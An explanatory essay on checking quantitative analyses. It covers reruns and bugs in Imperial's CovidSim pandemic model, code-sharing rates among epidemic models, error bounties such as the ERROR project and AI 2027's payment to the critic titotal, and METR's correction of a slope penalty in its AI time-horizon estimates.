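The program, whose public version is called CovidSim, is an individual-based simulation, meaning it represents each person separately. It uses census data to fill households with artificial people of realistic ages, then assigns them to schools and workplaces at realistic distances. When an infected person has contact with someone who can still catch the virus, the program draws a random number to decide whether the infection spreads. About a third of infections happen at home, a third at school or work and a third in the wider community.

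The analyst simulates a policy by changing the contact rates. Ferguson and colleagues, for example, assumed that half of the affected households would comply with household quarantine. They assumed that members of complying households would have 75% fewer contacts in the community but twice as many with each other.

Their central assumptions were that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others (the basic reproduction number, $R_0$) and that 0.9% of infected people would die. With no countermeasures, 81% of the population would catch the virus. Great Britain has about 65 million people, so anyone can roughly check the headline figure:

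$$65{,}000{,}000 \times 0.81 \times 0.009 \approx 470{,}000\text{ deaths}.$$

Even the 81% is close to the result of a textbook formula for a population that mixes evenly. If $z$ is the share of people who eventually catch the virus, then $z = 1-e^{-R_0 z}$, which gives 88% when $R_0$ is 2.4, so a hidden coding mistake can't have distorted the headline figure by much. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) reran the model at the University of Edinburgh for *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* and also found the main conclusions unsurprising. A virus that kills about 1% of the people it infects would kill hundreds of thousands in a population of 70 million.

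The simulation was more useful for comparing policies. The best three-month package combined isolating the sick, quarantining their households and social distancing by people over 70. It halved deaths to about 250,000 and cut peak demand for intensive care beds by two-thirds. Hospitals could provide only about 5,000 such beds. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that demand would still be at least eight times that number, under their more optimistic assumption about critical care. Their tables imply almost twelve times, since 180,000 beds would be needed without countermeasures and a third of that is 60,000.

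A stricter package added distancing for everyone and closed schools and universities whenever new intensive care cases passed a weekly threshold. With a threshold of 60, the simulation projected 8,700 deaths over two years. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that strict suppression of this kind was the only viable strategy. They had reached this view only in the previous few days, partly because experience in Italy and Britain had doubled the estimated need for intensive care. The advice changed because of this revised input rather than a correction to the calculation.

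### Why the code was not public

The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge explains in Communications of the ACM that the program had about 15,000 lines, which Ferguson's laboratory had adapted from several decades of earlier models. Ferguson said that there had been no time to do more, and that following professional software standards would have delayed the report. Saunders, in *The Challenges of Replicating the Ferguson Model*, quotes a description of the program as "thousands of lines of undocumented C", a programming language. Outsiders would have struggled to use the program without help.

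*Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* describes the culture of sharing code in infectious disease modelling as "still in its infancy". It adds that members of the government's modelling group typically peer-reviewed each other's methods and data rapidly. These reviewers could challenge assumptions but had little chance of finding coding mistakes.

In April, Imperial released a cleaned-up version that programmers from Microsoft and GitHub had helped prepare. According to Rice and colleagues, Imperial had still not released the original by the autumn. Nearly all the public checks therefore apply to the rewritten program.

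### Different results from the same seed

A computer generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so two runs with the same seed and inputs should give identical results. Researchers at Edinburgh soon found that two such runs of CovidSim gave different results. *Corona virus 16th May 2020* (2020), a forum post that copies a newspaper article, quotes their description. The only difference between the runs was that the second reused a file saved by the first, which recorded the network of people, schools and workplaces.

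The two predictions differed by around 80,000 deaths after 80 days, according to *Code Review of Ferguson's Model* (Denim, 2020), a critique that an anonymous programmer wrote for a website opposed to lockdowns. The developers first replied that they knew of small differences between runs and had always considered them acceptable because the model was random anyway. They advised the Edinburgh team to use a single processor thread, which makes the computer do one thing at a time. When that did not help, they found the fault. The program uses one pair of seeds to build the network and another to simulate the epidemic. It should have switched to the second pair at a point that made the epidemic identical whether the program had built the network or loaded it. An earlier change to the code had broken this, and the developers fixed it.

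A small difference in timing can produce the gap of 80,000 deaths that Denim presents as proof that the results were worthless. If deaths double every five days, a run that is five days ahead will show 160,000 deaths on a day when the other shows 80,000, even if both end with the same total. Rice and colleagues found that runs with different random numbers differed by about five days in when they peaked, but by only about 5% in total deaths. The fault was a real error that made the program harder to test, but it probably had little effect on the totals.

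The network could also vary from run to run. Several threads assigned people to schools and workplaces at the same time, and the result depended on the order in which they ran. tomgreen66 (2020) reported this in *The codebase is deterministic*, an online discussion with the developers, after checking the code with a commercial tool. The developers answered that all the resulting networks were equally valid and that runs were repeatable once the program had saved a network. tomgreen66 objected that one thread could use a count that another was about to change, which might slightly bias the assignments. tomgreen66 also asked how anyone would know whether a later edit had affected the results if they were not repeatable. Later in May the developers made this step single-threaded and reported no significant change in the results.

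Denim wanted journals to retract every paper based on the code and governments to stop funding academic epidemiology, but the evidence supported much less. Denim was right that the testing was poor. The developers had written in April that they had not had time to develop a proper regression test, which reruns a program after each change to see whether the results differ. But Denim did not identify a wrong number in Report 9. The video-game programmer John Carmack, who helped clean up the code, said the bugs were "generally in paths that weren't enabled or hit", as quoted in Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*.

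Denim also accused the team of averaging many runs to hide its bugs, but Report 9 used only one run for each scenario. One run is enough to tell 510,000 deaths from 250,000. It is weaker evidence for small differences, such as the estimate that closing schools and universities alone would reduce deaths by 2%, although that estimate was the same for all four closure thresholds that Ferguson and colleagues tried. Starting both scenarios from the same random seed does not remove the noise, because once one run uses a random number that the other does not, the two runs use the later numbers in the sequence for different purposes.

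### Eglen's reproduction

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, tested whether someone outside Imperial could obtain the published results. He did this through CODECHECK, a project in which a reviewer reruns a paper's code and issues a certificate if the code reproduces the results. CODECHECK (2020) published the certificate for Report 9 on 29 May. Cambridge's department of applied mathematics (DAMTP) supplied the high-performance computer, and Kacper Kornet assisted.

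Eglen ran the public version of CovidSim, not the original program, with Imperial's input files and fixed seeds. The program averaged ten runs for each scenario, and two scripts from Ferguson then summarised the output. The summaries were identical to those Ferguson had produced with the same version, and they gave the same tables when Eglen pasted them into Ferguson's spreadsheet.

Most of the new numbers differed from those in Report 9 itself by less than 5%. The certificate gives three reasons for the differences: the new program's results no longer varied between identical runs, it used a slightly different population file, and it averaged ten runs where Report 9 had used one. Some differences were larger. The strict package that had given 8,700 deaths gave 9,500 in the new version, or 9% more.

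Eglen's work was a computational reproduction, which reruns the authors' own code, rather than an independent reanalysis with a new model. The University of Cambridge stated that Eglen had not reviewed the epidemiology. In *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts*, published in *Nature*, Chawla (2020) likewise wrote that the test did not assess the simulation's scientific accuracy.

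The certificate does not cover the original program either, but a group of computational scientists from the Netherlands, Britain and Poland later tested that too. They reproduced Report 9's results exactly on Microsoft's cloud computing service. They could not get the same results on a Linux machine, and did not investigate why because Imperial no longer supported that version.

A rerun also repeats any mistake in the input files. Ferguson and colleagues defined school and university closure as closing all schools and three-quarters of universities. Rice and colleagues noticed that one of the released scenario files left out the university closures. If Ferguson's team used the same file in March, the published result was wrong by the report's stated method, and Eglen could not have detected the error by reproducing the numbers.

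The file belonged to a scenario with a surprising result, in which adding school and university closures to the best three-month package raised total deaths from about 260,000 to about 360,000. According to Rice and colleagues, the closures prevented many infections among young people during the first wave, so when the measures ended, the virus spread through the people who were still susceptible and reached more of the elderly. Rice and colleagues mention the missing universities only in passing and give no corrected figure, so it is unclear how much the omission mattered.

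### How uncertain the forecast was

In February 2021, the group that had reproduced the original results published a sensitivity study of how much CovidSim's predictions would change if its inputs were somewhat different. The group counted 940 input parameters, many of which had no role in simulating COVID-19. With advice from Imperial's team, it tested 60 of them and kept the 19 that had a noticeable effect. It gave each of the 19 a plausible range, such as 20% either side of the usual value, and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two versions of the strict package.

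The group measured spread as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The average spread was 19.5% for the inputs. For predicted deaths it was 61% in the stricter version and 39% in the looser one, so the model had amplified the uncertainty by factors of

$$\frac{0.61}{0.195}\approx 3.1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.39}{0.195}\approx 2.0.$$

The group calls the first figure an amplification "by 300%", but tripling is an increase of 200%. Three parameters caused about half of the variance in the stricter version and two-thirds in the looser one. They were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before sick people isolated themselves.

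In the stricter version, for which Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths, the average prediction was almost twice that figure, and some unlikely but possible outcomes were five to six times as high. In the looser version, a single run reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, while runs with other reasonable inputs reached that number in under 200.

These ranges still understate the uncertainty, because the group kept $R_0$ and the thresholds for starting and stopping the measures fixed within each version. Neither version's range captured Britain's actual deaths well, and the simulated epidemic started too slowly in both. Rice and colleagues got the best fit to the recorded deaths with an $R_0$ between 3.0 and 3.5, although they note that changing other inputs might have worked too. The highest $R_0$ in Report 9 was 2.6, and the central value came from the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan. $R_0$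 was a poorly known input, so the low values were not a quantitative error. Ferguson and colleagues also never claimed that their scenarios would match deaths in the following months.

So the program could reproduce its published results exactly and still predict the real epidemic wrongly. For the headline figure, the uncertainty from the fatality rate alone was far larger than the 5% difference between versions of the code. Ferguson and colleagues gave a range of 0.4% to 1.4% for the fatality rate, which corresponds to between 230,000 and 790,000 deaths if the number of infections stays the same.

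The case against relying on the three-month measures still held after these checks. A higher $R_0$ makes a weakly controlled epidemic only slightly worse when almost everyone catches the virus anyway. In the textbook formula, raising $R_0$ from 2.4 to 3 raises the share infected from 88% to 94%. The death totals for strict suppression were much more sensitive to the assumptions, because small changes in contacts or timing can determine whether an outbreak grows or shrinks. An official who treated 8,700 as a forecast would have planned for far too few deaths.

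### How many epidemic models can be rerun

Imperial released its code late and in rewritten form, but many modellers released none. *A meta-epidemiological assessment of transparency indicators of infectious disease models* used a text-mining program to examine 1,338 articles. Fewer than a quarter shared code or data, and 14% shared both. Papers on COVID-19 were slightly more likely than others to share code, but sharing did not differ greatly between 2019 and 2021. The program may have missed some files. A manual check suggested that data sharing was somewhat more common than the program had found, though most articles shared no data.

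Smaller surveys found higher rates of sharing. Jalali and others examined a highly selective sample of 29 articles on COVID-19 models from 2020, of which 48% shared code and 60% shared data. *Inter-rater reliability of the infectious disease modeling reproducibility checklist (IDMRC)* reports that over 70% of the COVID-19 modelling papers it assessed provided their data, but that progress in sharing the models themselves lagged. Data without code are of limited use for finding coding mistakes, because a checker has to write a new program and then work out why its results differ from the published ones.

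Teams that build models for policymakers seem to publish their code somewhat more often than the field as a whole. *Modelling practices, data provisioning, sharing and dissemination needs for pandemic decision-making* surveyed the teams behind 66 COVID-19 studies from 2020 to 2022, at 11 institutions in France, Belgium, Italy and the UK. The teams had made their code public for 31 of the studies (47%). This figure is self-reported, and the 11 institutions may not be typical of Europe. Even so, outsiders could not have rerun about half of these studies without asking the teams for the code.

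There is much less evidence on how often a rerun succeeds. Eglen checked three other prominent COVID-19 models in 2020. The first, from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, took several days to run but was otherwise mostly straightforward (Eglen, 2020, *CODECHECK certificate 2020-008*). The second, Imperial's estimate of how far European lockdowns had slowed the virus, came with all its code, and Eglen found it straightforward to reproduce, though it took several hours of computing (Eglen, 2020, *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011*). For the third, Imperial's study of the epidemic in individual American states, Eglen obtained qualitatively similar results, with some differences in the absolute values (Eglen, 2020, *CODECHECK certificate 2020-012*).

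Report 9 brings the total to four successes in four attempts, but these attempts can't establish a general success rate, because the same person made all four checks, the models were famous, and their authors had supplied code that worked. A useful rate would come from a random sample of published epidemic models, with those lacking code counted as failures. If the 1,338 articles were such a sample and a rerun needed both shared code and shared data, at most about 14% could be rerun successfully without the authors' help.

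## Cash rewards for finding errors: ERROR and AI 2027

Publishing the code makes an analysis easier to check, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to check it. Software companies such as Microsoft and Google offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report security flaws in their products. An error bounty pays people who report errors in published research. Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, argues that scientists now find errors mostly by luck. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* gives his example, an influential 2010 economics paper on national debt by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. Three years later, Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student, tried to replicate it for a class assignment and found that a key calculation included only 15 of the 20 countries it was meant to cover.

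In February 2024 Elson, Ian Hussey and Ruben Arslan launched Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research (ERROR). According to the University of Bern's *ERROR*, the programme has 250,000 Swiss francs and runs until January 2028. The team planned to review 100 papers in that time.

### How ERROR works

The team looks for psychology papers in respected journals, published since January 2015, that other researchers keep citing. It asks the authors for permission, partly because they are often the only people who can supply the data and code, and partly because Elson thinks the project will fail without researchers' support. If the authors agree, the team finds an expert with the right technical skills and no conflict of interest. The expert looks for coding mistakes, differences between the code and the text, statistics that do not support the conclusions, and inaccurate citations.

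Reviewers earn up to 1,000 francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that rises with the severity of any errors they find. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* puts the minimum for a reviewer who finds nothing at $285, or about 250 francs, and says that the largest bonus is for work that leads ERROR to recommend a retraction. Authors get 250 francs for answering questions and sharing their data, and 250 more if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

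The authors can reply to the reviewer's report. A third person, whom ERROR calls the recommender, then decides how serious the errors are. Minor errors need no correction. Moderate errors affect many of the results but not the core conclusions, and major errors affect a core conclusion. For moderate and major errors, ERROR recommends that the authors ask the journal for a correction, but it cannot make the journal publish one.

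These rules imply payments of 750 to 1,500 francs for a paper without errors, and up to 3,750 for one that should be retracted. The budget allows an average of 2,500 francs for each of the 100 planned reviews, including any staff costs.

### What the reviews found

The first review, from May 2024, covered a paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel on measuring people's ability to stop themselves from acting. Russell Poldrack of Stanford University focused on the paper's survey of earlier studies and checked 10% of them. *Bounty hunting for blunders*, in The Transmitter, reports that he found a coding mistake in one figure, some overlooked papers and some wrongly copied values, none of which affected the results. Wessel then had his trainees recheck every study, and they found more mistakes but also made new ones. He calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had both made the same error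 and never noticed. Nature reports a different figure from his simulation, a 96% chance that at least one error remained. Wessel reported the mistakes to the journal that had published the paper, and its editor decided they did not warrant a correction.

The most serious finding so far concerns a 2018 paper by Hehman and others on police killings in the United States. The paper reported that Black people made up a disproportionate share of those killed in regions where white residents showed more implicit racial prejudice, even after accounting for demographics. *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)* explains that the paper measured disproportion by subtracting Black people's share of the population from their share of those killed, which did not properly adjust for the size of the Black population. Suppose Black people are 2% of residents and 6% of those killed in one region, and 20% of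 residents and 60% of those killed in another. They are overrepresented threefold in both, but the difference is 4 percentage points in the first and 40 in the second. Anything that varies with the size of the Black population can therefore seem to predict disproportionate killing.

With a better adjustment, the link to prejudice was no longer significant, but a link to stereotypes associating Black people with weapons remained. The error was material because correcting it changed a core conclusion. The authors announced the finding themselves, and other researchers praised them for it in posts that ERROR (2025) shared on social media.

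A paper by Lades and others on people's moods during the COVID-19 pandemic had moderate errors. When researchers test many relationships, some will look significant by chance, so they often apply a stricter threshold. The authors wrote that they had done this, but they did it only in the supplementary material. According to *Error report for Lades et al. (2020)*, 11 of the 42 significant results in the main article failed the stricter test. The authors had also treated repeated answers from the same person as independent, but correcting that changed the significance of only one result.

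Two other reviews found minor errors. A paper on romantic attraction listed 38 predictors instead of 40 and used a method that can make predictions look too accurate. According to *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)*, the authors protected their conclusion by also testing their predictions on a separate group of people. The other paper's code no longer ran. The reviewer repaired it and reproduced the main results, and the authors promised to publish the working version (*Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)*). That paper predates the 2015 cut-off, so ERROR evidently makes exceptions.

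In July 2025 the statistician Andrew Gelman published a letter from Elson on his blog (Gelman, 2025, *The ERROR project*). Elson wrote that ERROR had completed four reviews, whereas the original plan required about one every two weeks. At the actual pace, the programme would complete about 11 reviews by January 2028, and if it spent its whole budget, each would cost more than 20,000 francs. At least six reports are now public, including one on a paper about genetically modified food whose problems included a few likely typos. All six papers contained errors, and ERROR recommended a correction for at least two of them.

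### Why consent biases the error rate

One of ERROR's aims is to estimate how common errors are, but most authors do not take part. Slashdot's *pay researchers to spot errors in published papers*, which quotes Elson, reports that 13 sets of authors had agreed by May 2024, after almost 60 invitations. By August, authors had agreed for 17 of 134 selected papers (13%). That is only about four more agreements from roughly 75 additional papers, though some of those authors may not have had time to answer. Most authors never replied. Others had lost their data or said they could not legally share it, and Elson does not press them.

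One major error in six papers would be a rate of 17%. Even if that rate held for all the papers whose authors agreed, the rate for the full 134 could be from 2% to 89%, depending on the papers nobody could check. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4% to 64%.

The true error rate is probably higher than the rate ERROR will find. Authors who suspect a serious mistake have good reason to refuse a review, and 250 francs is unlikely to change their minds. Authors may also influence which paper ERROR checks. Wessel, who had been to college with Elson, discussed with him which of Wessel's papers to review, and wanted one he had written alone so that no former student would suffer. Well-kept data and code have the opposite effect because they make errors easier to find, so a careful author's paper may yield a longer list of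 small mistakes than a careless author's.

*What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a larger project that covered a greater share of its target group. Teams tried to reproduce 64 of the 146 eligible articles from 2024 and 2025 in the journal *Psychological Science*, or 44%. They fully reproduced 58% of the articles when they started from the final data set, but only 28% when they started from the raw data. A rerun can fail because a file is missing, so these figures are not error rates. They still suggest that a reviewer who receives only the final data will miss any errors made while cleaning it.

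### The AI 2027 forecast and titotal's critique

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, offered bounties for finding errors in AI 2027, a scenario it published in April 2025. The scenario describes, month by month, how AI might become superintelligent in 2027. The group also published supporting research and simulation code. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

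In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of AI 2027's timelines forecast. The forecast estimates when AI companies will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The simpler of its two models starts from data on how long a task AI can complete, collected by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In early 2025 the best systems could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take people about 15 minutes. The model assumes that this length keeps doubling until it reaches the level needed for a superhuman coder.

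The forecasters gave roughly 40% to 45% probability to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, then $n$ doublings take

$$4.5\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^{n-1}) = 45\,(1-0.9^n)\text{ months}.$$

However large $n$ is, the total never exceeds 45 months, so the task length becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts. Twelve doublings, from 15 minutes to about 1,000 hours, take 32 months. Starting from tasks of 15 billionths of a second would require another 36 doublings but add only a year. A Reddit user put that absurd starting point into the forecasters' code. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035 because the simulation also included slower curves.

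titotal accepted that such a curve could be a reasonable approximation over a short period, but saw little evidence for choosing it. To show how little the data settled, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's measurements. They matched the data about equally well, but for 2030 one predicted an infinite task length and the other a few months.

Other complaints were closer to plain errors. The forecasters had publicised a graph of AI progress that did not come from their model. Its caption said each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%, and the version on the website showed the newest AI system at 30 minutes instead of 15. The second model, which the forecasters preferred, was supposed to start from a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the simulation used the forecasters' own dates instead. titotal first called this a falsehood, then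 found the dates in a table in the write-up and apologised, but still thought the write-up was misleading.

One of the forecasters' arguments supported the opposite of their conclusion. They thought AI companies had begun to release models sooner after training them, and took this as a sign of accelerating progress. Suppose a company finishes one model in January 2023 and releases it seven months later, then finishes another in January 2025 and releases it after one month. The releases are 18 months apart, but the models were finished 24 months apart, so progress was slower than the release dates suggest.

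### What the authors conceded

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. He agreed that the graph did not represent the model, dropped the argument about release dates, and accepted that the RE-Bench dates did not fit the rest of the forecast. He also promised to explain that the forecasters had used judgement to adjust those dates, and that even the "exponential" version accelerated once AI began to help with research. The authors awarded titotal $500.

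They did not concede the main point. Lifland still found accelerating doublings plausible, and argued that such a forecast has to include important factors even when there are no data on them. He called the model the "least bad" available, and maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. titotal thought that a model without good evidence or theory behind it should not guide anyone's decisions.

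Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly move the authors' overall median. He later struck that out and added that changes made in response plausibly would.

A revised model was already on the website by then. It made Lifland's median estimates about two years later, 2029 and 2030 in the two versions, and still gave a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. It treated the 10% figure as uncertain and let the doublings start accelerating later in some runs, which titotal thought made little sense. Lifland had released this revision before titotal published the critique, so the two-year shift is not evidence of what the bounty achieved.

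The graph's wrong data point and mismatched percentage are quantitative errors because they contradict the authors' own data and model. The choice of curve is a disputed assumption that affected the forecast far more. The $500 was for the points the authors conceded, which were mostly the less important ones.

### What each design pays for

ERROR chooses both the paper and the reviewer, while anyone could criticise AI 2027, even under a pseudonym. titotal needed no permission to review the code, which was public and only about 300 lines long. An open offer like this means readers don't have to ask for consent, but the authors still have to choose to publish their code and make the offer.

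ERROR also pays reviewers who find nothing, so when a review finds no errors, readers still know that a qualified person looked. When an open bounty pays only for errors and nobody claims it, the analysis may be sound, or nobody may have checked. Before Arslan helped found ERROR, he put an anonymous form online for reporting mistakes in his papers. He received only one submission, which led to a published correction. He then began paying for errors, as he describes in *Bug Bounty Program*. His public log of mistakes shows that one reward was a €10 donation to a malaria charity.

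ERROR accepts only errors, broadly defined, and grades them by their effect on the paper's conclusions. AI 2027 also rewarded an argument that changed its authors' minds. Rewarding persuasion suits a forecast, where the assumptions matter more than the arithmetic, but it makes the size of the reward harder to predict.

### Objections to paying for errors

An open bounty can attract more reports than anyone can check. For decades, the computer scientist Donald Knuth has credited $2.56 to the first person to find each error in some of his books. In November 2026 he stopped examining new reports until he could publish updated lists of known errors, because readers with AI tools were submitting them faster than he could check them. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026) adds that most of the recent reports he sampled repeated errors that others had already found. Paying only the first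 finder limits the money spent, but duplicate reports still take time to check. ERROR avoids this problem by assigning reviewers, and its larger bonuses for serious errors give them little reason to pad a report with typos.

Digital Science's *The TL;DR on… ERROR* quotes critics who fear that reviewers will hunt for errors for profit, and who dislike the term "bounty hunter". A commenter on Gelman's blog asked whether an author could plant a mistake and split the reward with a friend who reported it. Elson and Arslan replied that the author would have to wait years for the paper to become influential, and that the reward would be only a few thousand francs. ERROR also does not let authors nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers.

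The AI 2027 authors themselves decided which of titotal's points deserved money, and they had an obvious interest in treating the damaging ones as differences of opinion. But they paid a harsh critic promptly, and both the critique and the reply were public, so readers could judge for themselves. Some did, and one replied that the technical details still looked like free parameters chosen to match the authors' intuitions. ERROR's recommender is more independent, and the authors it reviews have only 250 francs and their reputations at stake.

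Whether the rewards are large enough depends on who does the work. Hussey says that reviewers may need more technical knowledge than the authors. Many people with that knowledge are doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, who risk their careers by criticising senior colleagues. Wessel thinks $1,000 would be enough for a postdoctoral researcher on $58,000 a year, or about four and a half days' pay. titotal's critique, which was not written for the money, was almost as long as the forecast's own write-up. If it took 50 hours, the $500 reward came to $10 an hour. Money also seems to be a weak incentive for security researchers, since a 10% increase in software bounties attracts only 1% to 2% more work. Higher rewards alone may therefore not bring in many more skilled reviewers.

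AI may make searching for errors much cheaper. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known errors AI systems could find in policy evaluation papers. The first reasoning models found about 30%, and a model released about 18 months later found 99% in the tests with one error per paper. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. If searching becomes this cheap, a bounty's main expense will be paying people to decide which reported errors are real and which matter.

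## The fitting mistake in METR's time-horizon estimates

The simpler of AI 2027's two timelines models started from task lengths measured by METR, and in March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated such lengths, which it calls time horizons. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the system will succeed half the time. The horizon describes how hard the task is, and the AI usually works several times faster than a person. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

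Many people build on METR's time-horizon estimates. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project as calling METR's benchmark the best available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the benchmark is also a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes the estimates, so a mistake in them can spread to other people's data. METR prioritizes testing models when the result is needed to assess the risk of AI acting autonomously.

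### From pass rates to a time horizon

In early 2026 METR's suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, times them, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where there are no usable times, an expert estimates the length. Each AI model typically attempts each task eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure.

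METR then fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time $t$, the model's predicted chance of success is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The fit chooses $h$ and $\beta$. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To find the 80% horizon, set $p$ to 0.8, which makes $\beta\log(h/t)$ equal to $\log 4$, and solve for $t$:

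$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $h$ at 12 hours, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours if $\beta$ is 0.6 and 3 hours if $\beta$ is 1. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in the length of tasks they complete reliably.

Even the 50% figure is easy to misread as an even chance of success on each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

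### A penalty on steep curves

METR intended to pick the $h$ and $\beta$ that made the observed passes and failures most probable. Statisticians do this by maximising the log-likelihood, $L$, which rises as the curve fits the results better. Until 3 March 2026, METR's code instead maximised, for each model,

$$10L-\beta^2.$$

The second term is a penalty that grows with the slope, so the fitted curve was flatter than the data supported. Analysts sometimes add such a penalty on purpose, to stop a curve from following random noise. In a research note later that month, METR called this penalty a mistake and said that pulling slopes towards zero was not well motivated.

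A flatter curve lengthens the estimated horizon for strong models and shortens it for weak ones. Suppose a strong model passes 80% of two-hour tasks, and there are few longer tasks for measuring where its success rate falls to 50%. With a slope of 0.8, its 50% horizon is $2\times4^{1/0.8}$, or 11.3 hours. If the penalty lowers the slope to 0.75, the horizon rises to 12.7 hours, although the model's results haven't changed. For a weak model that passes only 20% of two-minute tasks, the same change in slope shortens the horizon from 21 seconds to 19.

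The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, was 11 hours 59 minutes, so its earlier estimate cannot have been much above 15 hours. The correction raised the 80% horizons, which had generally been too low. METR kept the penalty in its code for convenience but multiplied $L$ by 100,000 instead of 10, which makes the penalty negligible.

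METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February. On 25 February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the latest results had turned the mood around the graph "from feverish to panicked". The correction came awkwardly soon afterwards, on 3 March.

METR's note does not credit anyone with finding the mistake. The note's comparison covers every model and labels the old penalty as the original one, which suggests that the mistake had been there since the first estimates in March 2025, about a year. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, but there is no evidence that either led to the discovery. Rerunning the code would only have repeated the mistake. To find it, an outsider would have had to read the code closely, or fit a new curve to the raw data and ask why the strongest models came out lower.

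### Whether the mistake mattered

METR's confidence intervals did not reveal the mistake either, because METR calculates them by redrawing the tasks at random many times and refitting the curve each time, and every refit included the penalty.

The error made progress look slightly too fast because it lowered the estimates for weak models and raised those for strong ones. A 20% reduction undoes a 25% inflation, which is about a third of a doubling, or roughly ten weeks of progress at one doubling every seven months. By comparison, one of the original paper's main authors, in a note for METR, points to an assumption in the AI Futures Project's timelines model about how much the doublings will speed up. Changing that assumption can move the arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

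At least one forecaster would probably have reached the same conclusion with either number. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Two days after the correction, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this forecast was much too low because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and guessed over 100 hours instead. An estimate of 15 hours would have strengthened the case for raising the forecast.

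### Larger uncertainties in the same estimate

In its note, METR also tested how much its time-horizon estimates depend on choices that reasonable people could disagree about. Several of these choices changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 more than the mistake had.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (after the correction) | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as passed | about 9 h |
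| Use one slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjust for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Use private tasks only and adjust for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The first change is only a thought experiment, in which giving the model a better record perversely lowers its time horizon. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the formula predicts that a model will fail a one-minute task only about once in 720 attempts. Real models fail easy tasks more often than that, for odd reasons. The fit can accommodate those failures only by flattening the whole curve. At a slope of 0.6, the predicted failure rate rises to about one in 53. The flatter curve then reaches 50% at a longer task length, so failures on trivial tasks can lengthen a strong model's horizon in the same way the penalty does.

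METR tried about ten other curves and fitting methods. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon to as much as double. The method that gave every model the same slope was best at predicting results on task families left out of the fit. METR's mistake was thus partly that it pulled the slopes in the wrong direction, since pulling each one towards the average would have improved the predictions.

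About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop came from a handful of long AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR attributes the drop to the large effect that a few tasks can have on one model's result, which seems right given how few long tasks there were.

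The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the horizons of models near the top of the range. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested reducing Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

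METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these. Its confidence intervals, which reflect that choice, have often extended a factor of two in each direction. According to Cotra, the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes every figure in the table.

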